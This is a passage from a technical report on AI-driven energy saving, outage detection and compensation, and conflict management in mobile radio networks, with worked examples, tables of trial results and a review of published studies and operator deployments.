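*Demo* (2026) divides the work of switching cells off among three programs in an emulated network. An rApp forecasts load and picks candidate cells, one xApp switches them off, and another handles the handovers. *RAN-JEPA* (2026) used real base station software on a laboratory bench, with four cells and up to 500 emulated phones. One cell always stayed on, and sleeping cells kept broadcasting their synchronisation signals, so the experiment could test handover and waking but not a real loss of coverage.

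### Schedule, threshold or forecast

A fixed schedule switches cells off at the same time each night. It needs no live data, and network staff know in advance which cells will be off. But business and nightlife districts empty at different hours. Nokia argues in *AI builds the foundation for zero energy use at zero traffic* that using one schedule for a large cluster saves considerably less energy than setting each cell separately, and harms service where the schedule does not fit the traffic. Nokia sells software for the cell-by-cell approach, but its argument is sound regardless.

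A threshold rule reacts to the actual load. *Mobile Network Control with a World Model* (Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation baseline in which a capacity cell sleeps when its load drops below 10% and wakes when the coverage cell's load exceeds 25%. The rule runs in the base station and responds within seconds, even to an event nobody predicted. Operators commonly restrict such rules to the hours between 1 and 7 a.m., so the cells stay on through quiet periods in the day.

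A learned forecast can find those periods. Bouton and colleagues, from Ericsson, trained a neural network to predict how load and speed in a sector will change if a capacity cell goes to sleep. Every hour, their controller uses the model to test many sequences of on and off decisions. It favours sequences that keep the capacity cell asleep the longest while keeping the coverage cell's average download speed above a limit of 50 or 60 Mbit/s, then applies only the first step of the best one. They compared the controller with the existing rule by replaying a week of records from 150 sectors of a live network.

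| Controller | Sleep per carrier (hours a day) | Samples with coverage cell at 60% load or more (%) | Switches per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 4.5 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Forecast, 50 Mbit/s limit | 18.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Forecast, 60 Mbit/s limit | 13.4 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| Forecast with uncertainty, 50 Mbit/s limit | 16.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Forecast with uncertainty, 60 Mbit/s limit | 11.0 | 1.5 | 4.3 |

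The forecast would have given two to four times as much sleep, and about three to five times as many heavily loaded samples. These figures are calculated, as the controller never switched a real cell. The load figures are pessimistic because they assume that all the traffic moves to a single carrier. The last two rows show that results from simulation may not hold on real data. Taking uncertainty into account made the controller more cautious in the simulator, but on real data it put cells to sleep less and still overloaded the coverage cell more often. Bouton and colleagues think this may reflect poor accuracy.

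The three methods also work together. Bouton and colleagues propose that the hourly controller should change only the thresholds, so the base station's own rule can still wake a cell between hourly decisions. The forecast then determines when sleep is worthwhile, and a mistake can be corrected before the next hourly decision.

#### Choosing how often to be wrong

A wrong forecast can keep a cell on needlessly, which wastes energy, or switch it off when users need it. In *A Practical AI-Driven Strategy for Cell On/Off Switching under Adaptable QoS Constraints*, Reiss, Catalan-Cid and colleagues (2026) let the operator set the balance between these two errors. Their neural network uses the last two and a half hours of load to estimate the probability that a 5G cell must be on in the next 15 minutes. The cell switches off only if this probability is below a cut-off. If the operator requires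 at least 10 Mbit/s per user and allows at most 5% wrong switch-offs, the cut-off is about 20%.

They tested it on records from 70 cells of a European operator. It achieved between 63% and 96% of the saving available with perfect foresight, but exceeded the limit on wrong switch-offs in several cases. An earlier version, in Reiss, Camps-Mur and colleagues' *Policy-Guided ML for Energy Savings* (2026), shows what stricter limits cost:

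| Minimum speed per user | Time off, up to 10% wrong switch-offs (%) | Up to 5% (%) | Up to 3% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Mbit/s | 73.1 | 67.9 | 57.2 |
| 15 Mbit/s | 47.4 | 44.6 | 41.8 |

The limit is a percentage of the time when the cell should be on. With a 15 Mbit/s minimum, the cell should be on for about 80 hours a week, so a 3% limit allows nearly two and a half hours of wrong switch-offs per cell each week. At that limit, speeds during the errors were on average 1.75 Mbit/s below the minimum, which few users would notice. But the test covered only one week, and a rare event could cause a much larger shortfall.

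### What a missed crowd costs

Suppose 1,000 capacity cells each save 0.3 kW for five hours a night, after subtracting the extra power that other cells use to serve the displaced phones. Together they save 1,000 × 0.3 × 5 = 1,500 kWh a night, or about 550 MWh a year. At an assumed price of €0.20 per kWh, that is worth €300 a night, or 30 cents per cell.

Suppose a football match goes to penalties, and the software, following its forecast, has already switched off two capacity cells in each of the ten sectors around the stadium. In each sector, the coverage cell can deliver 30 Mbit/s, and the two capacity cells could have added 120. If 100 people per sector want 1 Mbit/s each, the three cells together could serve them all, but the coverage cell alone gives each person only 0.3 Mbit/s. If the software waits 15 minutes for its next forecast, keeping the 20 cells off saves 1.5 kWh, worth 30 cents,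 while 1,000 people get poor service.

Keeping those 20 cells on all night would use an extra 30 kWh, only 2% of what the network saves, so an operator gives up little of that saving by barring switch-off near venues on event nights. Match schedules can help, and a study reviewed in *From Data to Deployment* (Kabeer, Nordin and Lau, 2026) used them to forecast crowds in Milan and Rome, but they do not show which matches will run late. A threshold rule in the base station is better protection because the hardware itself can wake in a fraction of a second.

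Published forecasts are a weak guide to such nights. Ten of the 14 traffic-forecasting studies that Kabeer and colleagues reviewed used the same records from Milan and Trentino, collected in 2013 and 2014. Simulations of energy savings also tend to leave out the moments when users would notice a mistake. Bouton and colleagues' simulator omits the base station's rapid wake-ups, so it cannot test how long users wait for a cell to return. Reiss and colleagues simulate moving 5G traffic onto 4G cells by adding up the loads, which does not show whether every phone could receive the 4G cells.

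### Savings on live networks

The most informative measurements come from China Mobile's 2024 trial, which *Towards AI-Native RAN* (2025) reports from the operator's perspective. The table's other figures come from suppliers or industry bodies: Ericsson (2025) for TDC NET; Kanukolanu (2026), in *Telecom has reached Level 4 autonomy in live networks*, for Rakuten Mobile; GSMA's *Ericsson* for Vodafone; and Zawya's *Ericsson and Ooredoo Qatar complete Automated Energy Saver proof of concept* for Ooredoo.

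| Network | Reported saving | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile, thresholds adjusted by traffic forecasts | 26.6% | Against no energy saving; 5.3 percentage points better than methods without AI |
| China Mobile, with delay-tolerant traffic also grouped into bursts | 34.2% | Against no energy saving; 12.9 points better than methods without AI |
| TDC NET, Denmark | About 5%, or 800 MWh in 2024 | Energy per gigabyte, in the part of the network covered |
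| Rakuten Mobile, Japan | About 20% | Energy of the radio network; no baseline given |
| Vodafone UK | Up to 33% | Daily power of 5G radio units at selected London sites |
| Ooredoo Qatar | About 15% | Radio power in a one-week proof of concept |

China Mobile's figures imply that its older methods, with fixed hours and thresholds, already saved 21.3%. An operator that uses such methods would therefore cut its remaining consumption by about 7% with the first AI system and 16% with the second. These figures are the relevant ones for deciding whether to buy the software, and they are closer to the 4% that Telenor and Ericsson obtained in simulation on top of Telenor's existing features, according to Telecoms Tech News. *Towards Energy- and QoS-aware Load Balancing for 5G Advanced* calculates a saving of 72%, but relative to cells that stay on all day.

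The Danish figure does not by itself show that the network used less power, because energy per gigabyte falls when traffic grows even if power use stays the same. Kanukolanu is head of sales at Rakuten Symphony, which sells the software that its sister company uses. GSMA's *Energy Implications of AI for mobile operators* (2026) puts savings in live deployments at 5–15%, but this range includes predictive maintenance and data-centre cooling. For Airtel, GSMA gives 8–10% as a potential future saving across about 200,000 sites.

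TM Forum has rated both the TDC NET and Rakuten Mobile systems at level 4 for saving energy, but the rating does not show which saves more.

### The limits people set

The simplest limit on switching cells off is a set of permitted hours. A window from 1 to 7 a.m. caps the saving at six hours a day, but it prevents an unexpected switch-off in the evening rush. Entel Peru's *RAN Energy Efficiency Optimization* (2026), the operator's evidence for an autonomy rating of 3.39, describes a more flexible limit. Engineers enter a minimum download speed, and the software calculates how much load each sector's coverage cell can carry before speeds fall below that minimum. It blocks switch-off in any period when the forecast load exceeds that amount.

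Engineers also choose which KPIs to monitor and how far each may deteriorate. Every day the software combines the KPIs into a score and compares it with the average of the past week. If the score is good, the software lets cells switch off at higher loads, and if it is bad, only at lower loads. In Entel Peru's example, download speed makes up half the score and dropped calls 15%, so a modest gain in speed could hide a rise in dropped calls. The separate limits for each KPI guard against this.

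Minimum signal needs its own limit because a coverage cell can have plenty of spare capacity and still not reach the back of a building. Entel Peru's system tracks the share of phone reports that show weak coverage. If the share rises too far while a carrier is off, the system blocks further energy-saving changes to the cell and rolls back the earlier one. An extract from its log for the end of December 2025 lists 16 blocked changes, nine of them for weak coverage, a sign of the coverage problems that the simulations leave out.

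The always-on coverage layer is meant to let every phone make emergency calls, but it works only for phones that can receive it and support its frequency. An operator should therefore exclude from switch-off any cell that is the only usable one in part of its area, however little traffic it carries.

People also have to name the sites where cells must stay on. A cell beside a hospital may be as quiet at 3 a.m. as one beside an empty office block, and traffic records alone would make both look suitable to switch off. The TM Forum questionnaire that Entel Peru answered lets human-written policies override the software's choice of cells. An operator can use such a policy to keep cells on at all hours at hospitals, fire stations and emergency control rooms.

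## Finding, diagnosing and covering outages

A failed cell can look the same in traffic figures as one the operator has switched off to save energy. Once software has ruled out the recorded switch-offs, it has to find the failures, work out what to do about them and keep people connected until the cells are back in service.

Asghar (2018), in *A New Paradigm for Proactive Self-Healing in Future Self-Organizing Mobile Cellular Networks*, attributes full outages to failed hardware or software and most partial outages to wrong settings. He cites an industry estimate that operators worldwide spent nearly $20 billion on outages and degraded service in 2015, almost 1.7% of their revenue.

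### Why some failures raise no alarm

A base station raises an alarm when its own monitoring registers a fault, such as a loss of mains power or a broken link to the core network, but this monitoring can miss some faults. *Cell Fault Management Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Mulvey, Foh and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a broken radio cable between the transmitter and the antenna. The transmitter may keep running and the management system may show a healthy cell, while phones nearby receive little or nothing.

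A single visible fault, such as a failed power supply, may trigger so many alarms that staff struggle to find the one that matters.

Automatic compensation for a silent outage cannot start until a site visit, a drive test or customer complaints reveal the fault, according to *A learning based approach for autonomous outage detection*. Large operators still have this problem. In *Uncovering Issues in the Radio Access Network by Looking at the Neighbors* (2025), Suárez-Varela and Lutu, researchers at the Spanish operator Telefónica, write that commercial monitoring tools miss some faults and that, in the worst case, the operator learns of them from customers.

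### Learning what is normal

The simplest detector compares a measurement with a fixed limit, such as two hours without a completed call. That limit might suit a cell in a city square at noon, but it would flag one on a mountain road every night. *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026) reports that fixed limits miss serious faults in busy hours and cause needless callouts in quiet ones. Its software learns four limits from the network's recent behaviour, including how long a cell may stay inactive before an alarm, and retrains every day. The researchers had data from 10,648 cells but no record of the correct limits, so they derived the training targets from percentiles of the data, and a model that matches those targets closely may not give engineers more useful alarms.

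#### The cell's own history

A detector can instead compare each cell with its own past. AESOP, a system from AT&T, does this for whole base stations. Deb, Ge and colleagues, in *AESOP* (2017), describe how it collects several months of measurements and sorts them by base station, hour and day of the week. It excludes the hours around repairs and maintenance, so that known faults do not count as normal. A new value x below the usual range gets the score

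s = max(0, 0.5 × [1 − (Q1 − x) / (3 × IQR)])

Q1 is the 25th percentile of past values for that hour and weekday, and IQR is the difference between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Values between the two percentiles score 0.5. If the percentiles for download speed at 6 p.m. on Tuesdays are 24 and 28 Mbit/s, a speed of 18 scores 0.25, and anything at or below 12 scores 0. AESOP uses the median score over two hours, so a single bad 15-minute period does not count as a fault.

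#### Clusters and autoencoders

Clustering software groups similar observations without labels. K-means, a common method, places a chosen number of centres among past observations and treats a new observation far from every centre as suspicious. *Self-Healing 6G Networks-in-Network for Resilient Wireless Communication* (Lindenschmitt, Aghai and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory demonstration of k-means trained only on normal radio signals, so it could flag kinds of interference missing from the training data. An alarm could trigger a small network to switch channels automatically. The demonstration used a simulated jammer and two channels, and it did not cover failed cells.

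In *Framework for Behavioral Analysis of Mobile Networks*, Trujillo, de-la-Bandera and colleagues (2021) look for changes in how a cell behaves by combining clustering with supervised learning. They use a self-organising map, which places similar patterns close together on a grid, for the clustering and a random forest for the supervised learning.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its inputs into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct them. After training on data from healthy cells, it reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of measurements much less accurately than familiar ones. In a healthy cell, for example, data traffic rises with the number of connected phones. If many phones are connected but very little data flows, each figure may be within its normal range, but the combination produces a large reconstruction error.

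Unusual figures can come from a street festival as well as from a broken cable, and these methods do not show which.

#### Reports from phones

Phones can reveal a failure that the base station cannot detect. If phones near a mast normally report −75 dBm from its cell and now report −105 dBm from a more distant one, the nearby cell has probably stopped transmitting properly. *A learning based approach for autonomous outage detection* uses the reports from "minimisation of drive tests" in this way. But phones with no signal cannot report anything until they reach another cell, and an area with few active phones may produce few reports.

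Asghar found that many earlier detectors needed complete coverage data and were easily misled by random variation in the signal. He tested a deep neural network in simulations with different numbers of phones and amounts of signal variation. He compared it with k-means, an autoencoder and a support vector machine, which learns a boundary between healthy and failed examples.

#### The cell's neighbours

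A crowd affects several cells at once, while a broken cable usually affects one. Suárez-Varela and Lutu use this difference in c-ANEMON, a detector based on a graph neural network. A graph neural network works on points and the links between them, which here are a cell and its nearest neighbours. The software works as follows:

1. It rescales each neighbour's recent load to resemble that of the cell under examination.
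2. It gives each neighbour a weight, according to how useful the neighbour is for predicting the cell.
3. It predicts the cell's load as the weighted average of the neighbours' rescaled loads, and uses the spread between them as a measure of uncertainty.
4. It divides the difference between predicted and actual load by the spread, and flags the cell if the result exceeds a threshold.

Suppose three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rescaled loads of 40%, 36% and 46%. The prediction is 40%, and the software's formula gives a spread of 4.4 points. If the cell's actual load is 5%, the score is 35 / 4.4, or about 8, which is a strong sign of a fault. If a concert doubles the neighbours' rescaled loads, the prediction rises to 80% and the spread to 8.8 points. A load of 78% then scores only 0.2, although a detector that used only the cell's own history would probably flag it.

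Suárez-Varela and Lutu tested the system on three months of hourly data from a European metropolitan area with 7,890 cells. Its predictions were accurate in an area missing from its training data and during a mass event. An operator could therefore train one model in a small area and use it across a region with similar equipment, whereas many earlier methods need a model for each cell.

The way the researchers prepared the data may hide some failures. They excluded the 17% of cells that were missing more than half their data, and filled smaller gaps by repeating the last available value. Most gaps probably came from faults in data collection, but if a cell stops reporting because it has failed, repeating its last value makes it look healthy for longer.

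| Method | Compares a cell with | Main advantage | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A limit set by engineers | Easy to understand and check | Ignores normal changes over the day |
| Own history | The same hour and weekday in the past | Adapts to each cell | Flags festivals and holidays |
| Clustering | Groups of past observations | Needs no labelled faults | Treats an old, common fault as normal |
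| Autoencoder | Combinations of measurements in the training data | Can notice odd combinations of normal values | Flags harmless changes in how people use the network |
| Graph network | Neighbouring cells at the same time | Allows for crowds and holidays | May miss a fault that affects the whole neighbourhood |

### Why most alerts can be false

Silent outages are rare, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 50 of a network's 50,000 cells are failing silently. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of healthy cells would produce about 48 correct alerts and 500 false ones.

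| | Failing cells | Healthy cells | All cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 500 | 548 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 49,450 | 49,452 |
| Total | 50 | 49,950 | 50,000 |

Only 48 of the 548 alerts are real, fewer than one in ten. The detector still classifies about 99% of all cells correctly, but software that never raised an alert would classify about 99.9% correctly. An operator should therefore ask a supplier what share of alerts are real rather than how accurate the detector is.

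The table covers a single check. If the detector runs every hour and flags different healthy cells each time, it produces 12,000 false alerts a day.

If software restarted every flagged cell, it would interrupt service in 500 healthy cells to reach 48 faulty ones. Re-tilting the antennas around each flagged cell would add interference around those 500 healthy cells, where there is no coverage gap to fill. Collecting more measurements from phones, for example, is safer to automate because it does little harm when an alert is false.

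A second check can justify stronger action. If it has the same error rates as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, about 45 real alerts and 5 false ones pass both, so nine in ten are real. But two models that use traffic data are likely to make the same mistakes, such as flagging the cell beside a school on the first day of the holidays. Phones' signal reports would be a better second check on a traffic-based alert.

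Another option is to set a much stricter threshold. AT&T required AESOP's rules to flag fewer than 0.005% of normal cases, and under that limit most of the rules caught between 15% and 55% of the relevant faults. With a false-alarm rate of 0.005% and a detection rate of 30%, the network in the example would get 15 real alerts and two or three false ones. Software could act on these alerts with some confidence, but 35 failing cells would go unnoticed.

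c-ANEMON reduces false alerts by discarding unreliable predictions. It makes no judgement if the prediction depends on very few neighbours, or if those neighbours did not follow the cell's load closely in the past. An isolated rural cell may therefore often go unchecked, although its failure could leave people with no other signal.

Even after this filtering, many anomalies may not need a repair. Suárez-Varela and Lutu inspected anomalies that had lasted at least six hours and classed 45.95% as more likely to need attention from staff. RCR Wireless' *How close are AI-based self-healing networks to a reality?* (2026) reports that practitioners advise operators to make detection and automatic repair reliable before pursuing full autonomy.

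### Diagnosis from labelled faults

Mulvey and colleagues split diagnosis into two tasks that researchers often treat as one. During an outage, the operator needs to choose an action that restores service. Afterwards, engineers look for the root cause to prevent the fault from returning. A high rate of dropped calls might come from failed hardware, a wrong antenna tilt or a change in the surroundings, such as a new building that weakens the signal, and restarting the base station would not fix the last of these.

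An operator can train a classifier to diagnose faults if it has enough past cases in which an engineer identified the cause. *Towards Addressing Training Data Scarcity Challenge in Emerging Radio Access Networks* (2023) describes a study that used simulated examples of four faults: a complete outage, low transmission power, too much uptilt and too much downtilt. An ordinary classifier can only choose among the causes in its training data, so one trained on these four faults might label a corroded cable "low transmission power" because the symptoms are similar.

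Labelled examples are scarce because each type of fault is rare and engineers under pressure to restore service may record what they did but not why. AT&T's repair logs, for instance, do not include the reason for a restart. Labels also go out of date as equipment changes. In three months, Deb and colleagues found five combinations of software version and configuration in one metropolitan area, and a rule learned for one combination may not work for another.

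Researchers can use simulators to supplement a small set of real measurements. The University of Oklahoma developed SyntheticNET, a simulator of 4G and 5G networks that can import data from common databases and spreadsheets. It models details such as handover, according to *From Simulators to Digital Twins for Enabling Emerging Cellular Networks* (2024). But a simulator produces only the faults that someone has programmed, with the symptoms that person expected, so it helps most with known faults that are too rare to provide enough real examples.

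### Learning repairs from engineers

AESOP avoids the need for labelled causes by learning when a particular repair works. Deb and colleagues tested it on restarts of base stations, using three months of records from about 1,800 of them on the US East Coast. Each base station reported about 1,100 measurements every 15 minutes. The system learns as follows:

1. It takes the log of past restarts and removes those done for software upgrades or during maintenance. It also removes restarts with no service problem beforehand and those that brought no improvement.
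2. For each remaining restart, it takes the measurements from the worst moment in the previous 12 hours. It adds a sample of measurements from normal operation for comparison.
3. It groups the examples by software version, configuration and "symptom", which means the set of main KPIs that had deteriorated most. The symptom takes the place of the missing label.
4. For each group, it learns a rule that adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a probability that the case calls for a restart. It then sets the cut-off high enough to keep false alarms below 0.005%.

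One group can contain several kinds of fault, so AESOP can learn another rule from the cases the first rule missed. In one group, the first rule caught 53% of the cases, the second caught 23% of the rest, and the third caught 15% of those left. Together they should catch 1 − 0.47 × 0.77 × 0.85, or about 69%, of the cases.

In a two-week test, AESOP recommended about 40% of the successful restarts with high confidence before engineers carried them out. This share covers only symptoms for which AESOP had a rule. Because it also excludes failed restarts, it does not show how AESOP handles problems that engineers tried and failed to fix with a restart.

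Checking 1,800 base stations every 15 minutes means 172,800 checks a day. If the false-alarm rate of 0.005% applied to every check, the software would recommend about nine unnecessary restarts a day. The actual number should be lower, because AESOP applies a rule only to base stations with a matching symptom.

AESOP also recommended some restarts that no engineer carried out within 24 hours. These could be false alarms or faults that the engineers missed, and it is impossible to tell which from the log. Deb and colleagues evaluated only the recommendations and left other software to automate the restarts.

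AESOP can also copy engineers' habits. If a restart relieves a recurring fault for a few hours, AESOP may record a success and recommend another restart next time, even though the faulty part is still in place.

### Why an influential measurement may not be the cause

AESOP's rules are fairly easy to read because each uses a few dozen of about 2,200 candidate measurements. Engineers can see which measurements have the largest weights and investigate those first. But a large weight means that a measurement helps predict a successful restart, not that what it measures caused the fault.

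The measurement that most influences a model's output may be a consequence of the fault. For example, if a damaged cable weakens a cell's signal, handovers into the cell start to fail, and the failure count may become the model's most influential input. An engineer who responded by changing the handover offsets would leave the damaged cable in place.

A model may also link a change to faults because a hidden factor affects both. Suppose an operator installs a new software version first on its oldest base stations, which break down more often because of their age. The model will associate the new version with faults, although going back to the old one would not prevent any. The same confounding causes errors in software that chooses cell settings.

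When several measurements carry the same information, how a model weights them can be almost arbitrary. A single dropped call increases several counters at once, and a model may give most of the weight to one of them. Retraining on another month's data could shift that weight to a different counter, even though the physical cause has not changed.

Mulvey and colleagues note that deep learning relies on correlations between measurements and takes no account of engineering principles. Explanations of a model's output describe those correlations, so engineers still have to test the suspected cause. For example, they can replace a suspect cable and see whether the symptoms disappear, or compare old and new software on base stations of the same age.

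### Covering the hole

When a cell fails, operators normally try a restart or another remote repair first. Compensation generally begins only after such repairs have failed, according to 3G4G, a mobile technology tutorial site.

During an outage, neighbouring cells can extend their coverage by raising their power or reducing their downtilt. Raising power is simpler, but many base stations already transmit at the maximum, so tilt is the main option.

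In this example, a neighbouring cell with a 32-metre mast and a 10° beam reduces its downtilt from 8° to 3°. The signal changes are calculated with the antenna formula used for tilt control, but the starting signals are invented. A phone needs at least −115 dBm for service.

| Distance from the neighbour's mast | Signal at 8° (dBm) | Signal at 3° (dBm) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m, in the neighbour's own area | −70 | −78 | Weaker signal, but still good |
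| 1,200 m, at the near side of the hole | −118 | −113 | Service restored |
| 1,800 m, further into the hole | −125 | −120 | Still no service |

When a neighbouring cell redirects its beam to cover an outage, people near its mast lose signal strength, and interference rises in other cells that the beam now reaches. The neighbouring cell also serves more people. If it had 40 active users and takes on 20 more, each person's equal share of its capacity falls by a third. The new users are far from the mast and need more transmission time for the same amount of data, so speeds may fall further.

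Amirijoo's *Cell Outage Management in LTE Networks* describes the goal of compensation as meeting the operator's targets as far as possible, because the normal targets may be impossible to meet during an outage. Compensation can therefore achieve this goal and still leave some people without service.

#### How reinforcement learning chooses

Choosing which neighbouring cells to adjust is difficult because their effects overlap. If six neighbours can each tilt their antennas up, tilt them down or leave them unchanged, a single step has 729 possible combinations, before counting changes in power.

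Reinforcement learning suits this kind of repeated adjustment. The state might include the neighbours' current tilts, power and loads, and signal reports from phones around the coverage hole. Moysen and Giupponi describe research in which the learner adjusted power alone, tilt alone or both, and each version improved performance. *A learning based approach for autonomous outage detection* combines fuzzy logic with reinforcement learning to adjust the power and antennas of neighbouring cells in simulation.

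The reward determines how much harm the neighbours' users may suffer. A simple version would be

reward = people restored − w × people harmed

Suppose one plan restores service to 60 people but leaves 20 users in neighbouring cells with speeds below an agreed minimum. Another plan restores service to 45 people and leaves 5 users below the minimum. With w = 0.5, the first plan scores 50 and the second 42.5, so the controller chooses the first. With w = 2, the scores are 20 and 35, so it chooses the second. The operator has to choose w, as with the weights for tilt control.

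A live network has too few outages for a learner to practise on, so *Machine Learning Based Near-Real-Time Cell Outage Compensation* (2024), from the telecoms software company Amdocs, uses simulated ones. It compares a single agent with several cooperating agents that adjust antenna tilt. It also compares deep Q-networks, in which a neural network replaces the table of Q-values, with proximal policy optimisation, which improves the policy directly but limits the size of each update.

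*Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Resilience Optimization in 5G RAN* (2024) points out that most compensation methods assume one failed base station and adjust only the sites next to it. That is reasonable when a part breaks, but a hurricane can disable many sites at once, including the neighbours that would have covered the gap.

### A live trial in Australia

Live trials are valuable because much research on network optimisation uses only stored data. Of the 72 studies that Kabeer and colleagues reviewed, 45 went no further than offline analysis.

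In July 2026, the Australian operator Optus and Nokia reported a trial of automatic compensation on Optus's 4G and 5G network in Sydney and Brisbane. *Optus trials Nokia automation to restore mobile coverage* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the software detects that a cell is down, estimates the loss of coverage and selects neighbours to help. The software then changes their antenna tilt, monitors KPIs in the area and reverses the changes once the outage is over.

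During planned outages, the software restored up to 47% of the lost coverage area and up to 50% of the affected connections. Mitchell gives no averages, and the companies' figures leave out the effect on people whom the neighbouring cells were already serving.

Planned outages make good tests because engineers can prepare measurements and restore the site if necessary. Unplanned outages may affect several sites or happen when neighbouring sites are already at capacity. Optus plans to introduce the system over six to twelve months and use it for both planned and unplanned outages.

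The trial's software can miss silent outages because it reacts to alarms, changes in cell status and lost management links, and a silent outage may produce none of these. Optus says the software can respond within minutes, and sometimes seconds, while KPI-based monitoring can take 15 minutes or longer. The slower monitoring would still have to detect a silent outage before compensation could begin.

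### Storms and fires

T-Mobile US has published the most detail on automatic compensation in disasters. If a site fails, its SON software can tilt neighbouring antennas, raise their power and redirect traffic, according to T-Mobile's *Preparados para todo*. The software also spreads the load so that those neighbouring sites do not become congested. During power cuts, it reduces power use to make batteries and generators last longer.

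T-Mobile's *Built Tough* (2025) reports more than 5,000 automated adjustments and 121,000 antenna tilts during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024. The software made over 12,000 more adjustments during the Southern California fires in January 2025. These figures show that automatic control worked on a large scale in a damaged network, but they do not measure how many people got service back as a result. Some of the tilts might have happened anyway, because the software adjusts antennas every day.

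T-Mobile (2024) reports that Helene affected 30% of the company's sites in its path, but only about 10% of customers there lost coverage in the first 24 hours. Within 72 hours, fewer than 1% were still affected. Automatic tilting may have contributed, but T-Mobile had also built overlapping coverage, installed backup power and sent out mobile equipment. It credits all these measures together, so we cannot tell from these figures how much the software contributed.

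The company's accounts also show which work was automatic:

| Task | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Routine changes to tilt and other settings to extend coverage or relieve congestion | Software |
| Lower power use at sites running on batteries or generators | Software |
| Tilting antennas towards rescue operations, shelters and hospitals | Engineers, working remotely |
| Deciding which places need service first | Emergency teams, with public safety agencies |
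| Bringing generators and mobile cells, and repairing sites | Field crews |

After a tornado in Texas, staff remotely tilted antennas on a nearby tower to help emergency workers. *Built Tough* presents this as an example of a self-organising network, but people chose where to aim the antennas.

T-Mobile has since given the software more freedom. In Fierce Network's *T-Mobile CTO* (2026), the company's technology chief, John Saw, says that the network can now adapt to a storm "autonomously without a lot of manual intervention". In trials, the latest version made adjustments almost 60% faster. Saw gives no figures on how often the adjustments help or do harm.

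Neighbouring cells can compensate for a failed cell only if they still have power and a connection to the core network. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, analysed American wireless outages between 2009 and 2016 and found that carriers attributed 87% of those caused by physical incidents to a failure in another provider's network on which they relied. If a cable serving a whole district is cut, all the district's cells may lose their connection together, and tilting their antennas will not restore service. Outages after natural disasters had a median length of 19 to 36 hours, so compensation may have to handle both heavy evening traffic and light night traffic.

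### What still needs people

Software can work around a broken cable, but a technician has to replace it. Before Winter Storm Gianna in January 2026, T-Mobile relied on its software to adapt the network and positioned technicians, generators and mobile cells near the areas at risk (T-Mobile, 2026). Crews sometimes have to wait for floods or fires to recede before they can reach a site.

When neighbouring cells successfully compensate for a failed one, repairing it can seem less urgent. Mulvey and colleagues call a failure that the network has worked around a "dormant fault", and they assume that the operator records and manages such faults in a separate process. Without that process, a cell could stay broken for weeks because its neighbours keep the district's KPIs within limits. A second failure nearby would then cause a much larger coverage hole. The operator should keep the repair order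 open until the original cell is working and its neighbours have returned to their previous settings.

People also have to decide which areas take priority. After a storm, an antenna might be able to serve either a shelter with 200 people or a road where 500 drivers have a weak signal. Counting users would favour the road, and only someone in contact with the emergency services may know that the shelter has no other way to call an ambulance. An operator can give such places a higher weight in advance, but it cannot predict where every shelter or rescue base will be.

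Faults that nobody has labelled need the most investigation. An anomaly detector may show that a cell is behaving abnormally, but a classifier has no label for a new fault, and AESOP has no successful repair to copy. An engineer has to compare records, visit the site if necessary and try possible remedies. If the engineer records the cause as well as the repair, the case can become a training example.

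## Keeping automatic functions from working against one another

Outage compensation and coverage optimisation both adjust antenna tilt and power, while energy saving and load balancing respond to the resulting traffic. A SON function can therefore pass every test when run alone but still harm the network when run with others, because it cannot distinguish their changes from changes in traffic or surroundings.

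*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) showed two xApps working against each other on a network emulator with one base station and six phones. One xApp gave ordinary data traffic a large share of the cell's capacity to maximise speed, and users received about 4 Mbit/s. The other saved energy by allocating only about 5 of the 50 available blocks of capacity. When both ran together, the allocation swung back and forth. Speed was about half what the first xApp achieved alone, and the cell used more capacity than it did with the second alone, so neither xApp achieved its goal.

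The test exaggerates one aspect of the problem, because each xApp drew a new random allocation around a fixed average every quarter of a second and so could not adapt to the other. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the paper gives a different figure, 31.8%, elsewhere for the same pair.

### Three kinds of conflict

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

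- **Direct:** two functions set the same parameter. For example, a coverage function requests 1 dB more power in a cell while an energy saver requests 1 dB less.
- **Indirect:** two functions set different parameters that are known to affect the same KPI or boundary. For example, a tilt controller and a handover function can both move the edge of a cell.
- **Implicit:** nobody knows of the link in advance. Suppose an energy saver spaces out a cell's broadcast signals, so phones measure the cell less often and some handovers come too late. If engineers have not recorded that link, they can discover it only from the data.

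Software can find direct conflicts by comparing lists of parameters. To find indirect ones, it also needs a map of which parameters affect which KPIs. An implicit conflict becomes an indirect one once engineers add the missing link to the map.

Two functions can conflict even when they move a setting in the same direction. ETSI's *TS 128 628 V18.0.0* (2024), a standard for managing SON functions, notes that handover optimisation and load balancing may do this by changing an offset by different amounts. A function can also conflict with an engineer. If an engineer changes an offset by hand while a SON function is working on it, the standard requires the function to take the change into account and repeat its analysis.

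### A switch-off that looks like an outage

Suppose a capacity cell and a coverage cell serve the same sector, next to a third cell. An energy saver, an outage detector and a load balancer from different suppliers each check the network every 15 minutes. The energy saver switches off the capacity cell when its load is below 10% and switches it back on when the coverage cell's load exceeds 25%. The outage detector has no access to the energy saver's records, so it treats a cell without traffic as failed. The figures are invented.

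| Time | Event | Load of coverage cell (%) | Load of neighbour (%) | Handovers in next 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:45 | All cells are on | 14 | 30 | 40 |
| 01:00 | Energy saver switches off the capacity cell, which has a load of 8% | 22 | 30 | 60 |
| 01:15 | Detector reports an outage, and compensation reduces the neighbour's downtilt from 8° to 3° | 17 | 42 | 110 |
| 01:30 | Load balancer moves users from the neighbour to the coverage cell | 28 | 33 | 120 |
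| 01:45 | Energy saver wakes the capacity cell | 16 | 33 | 90 |
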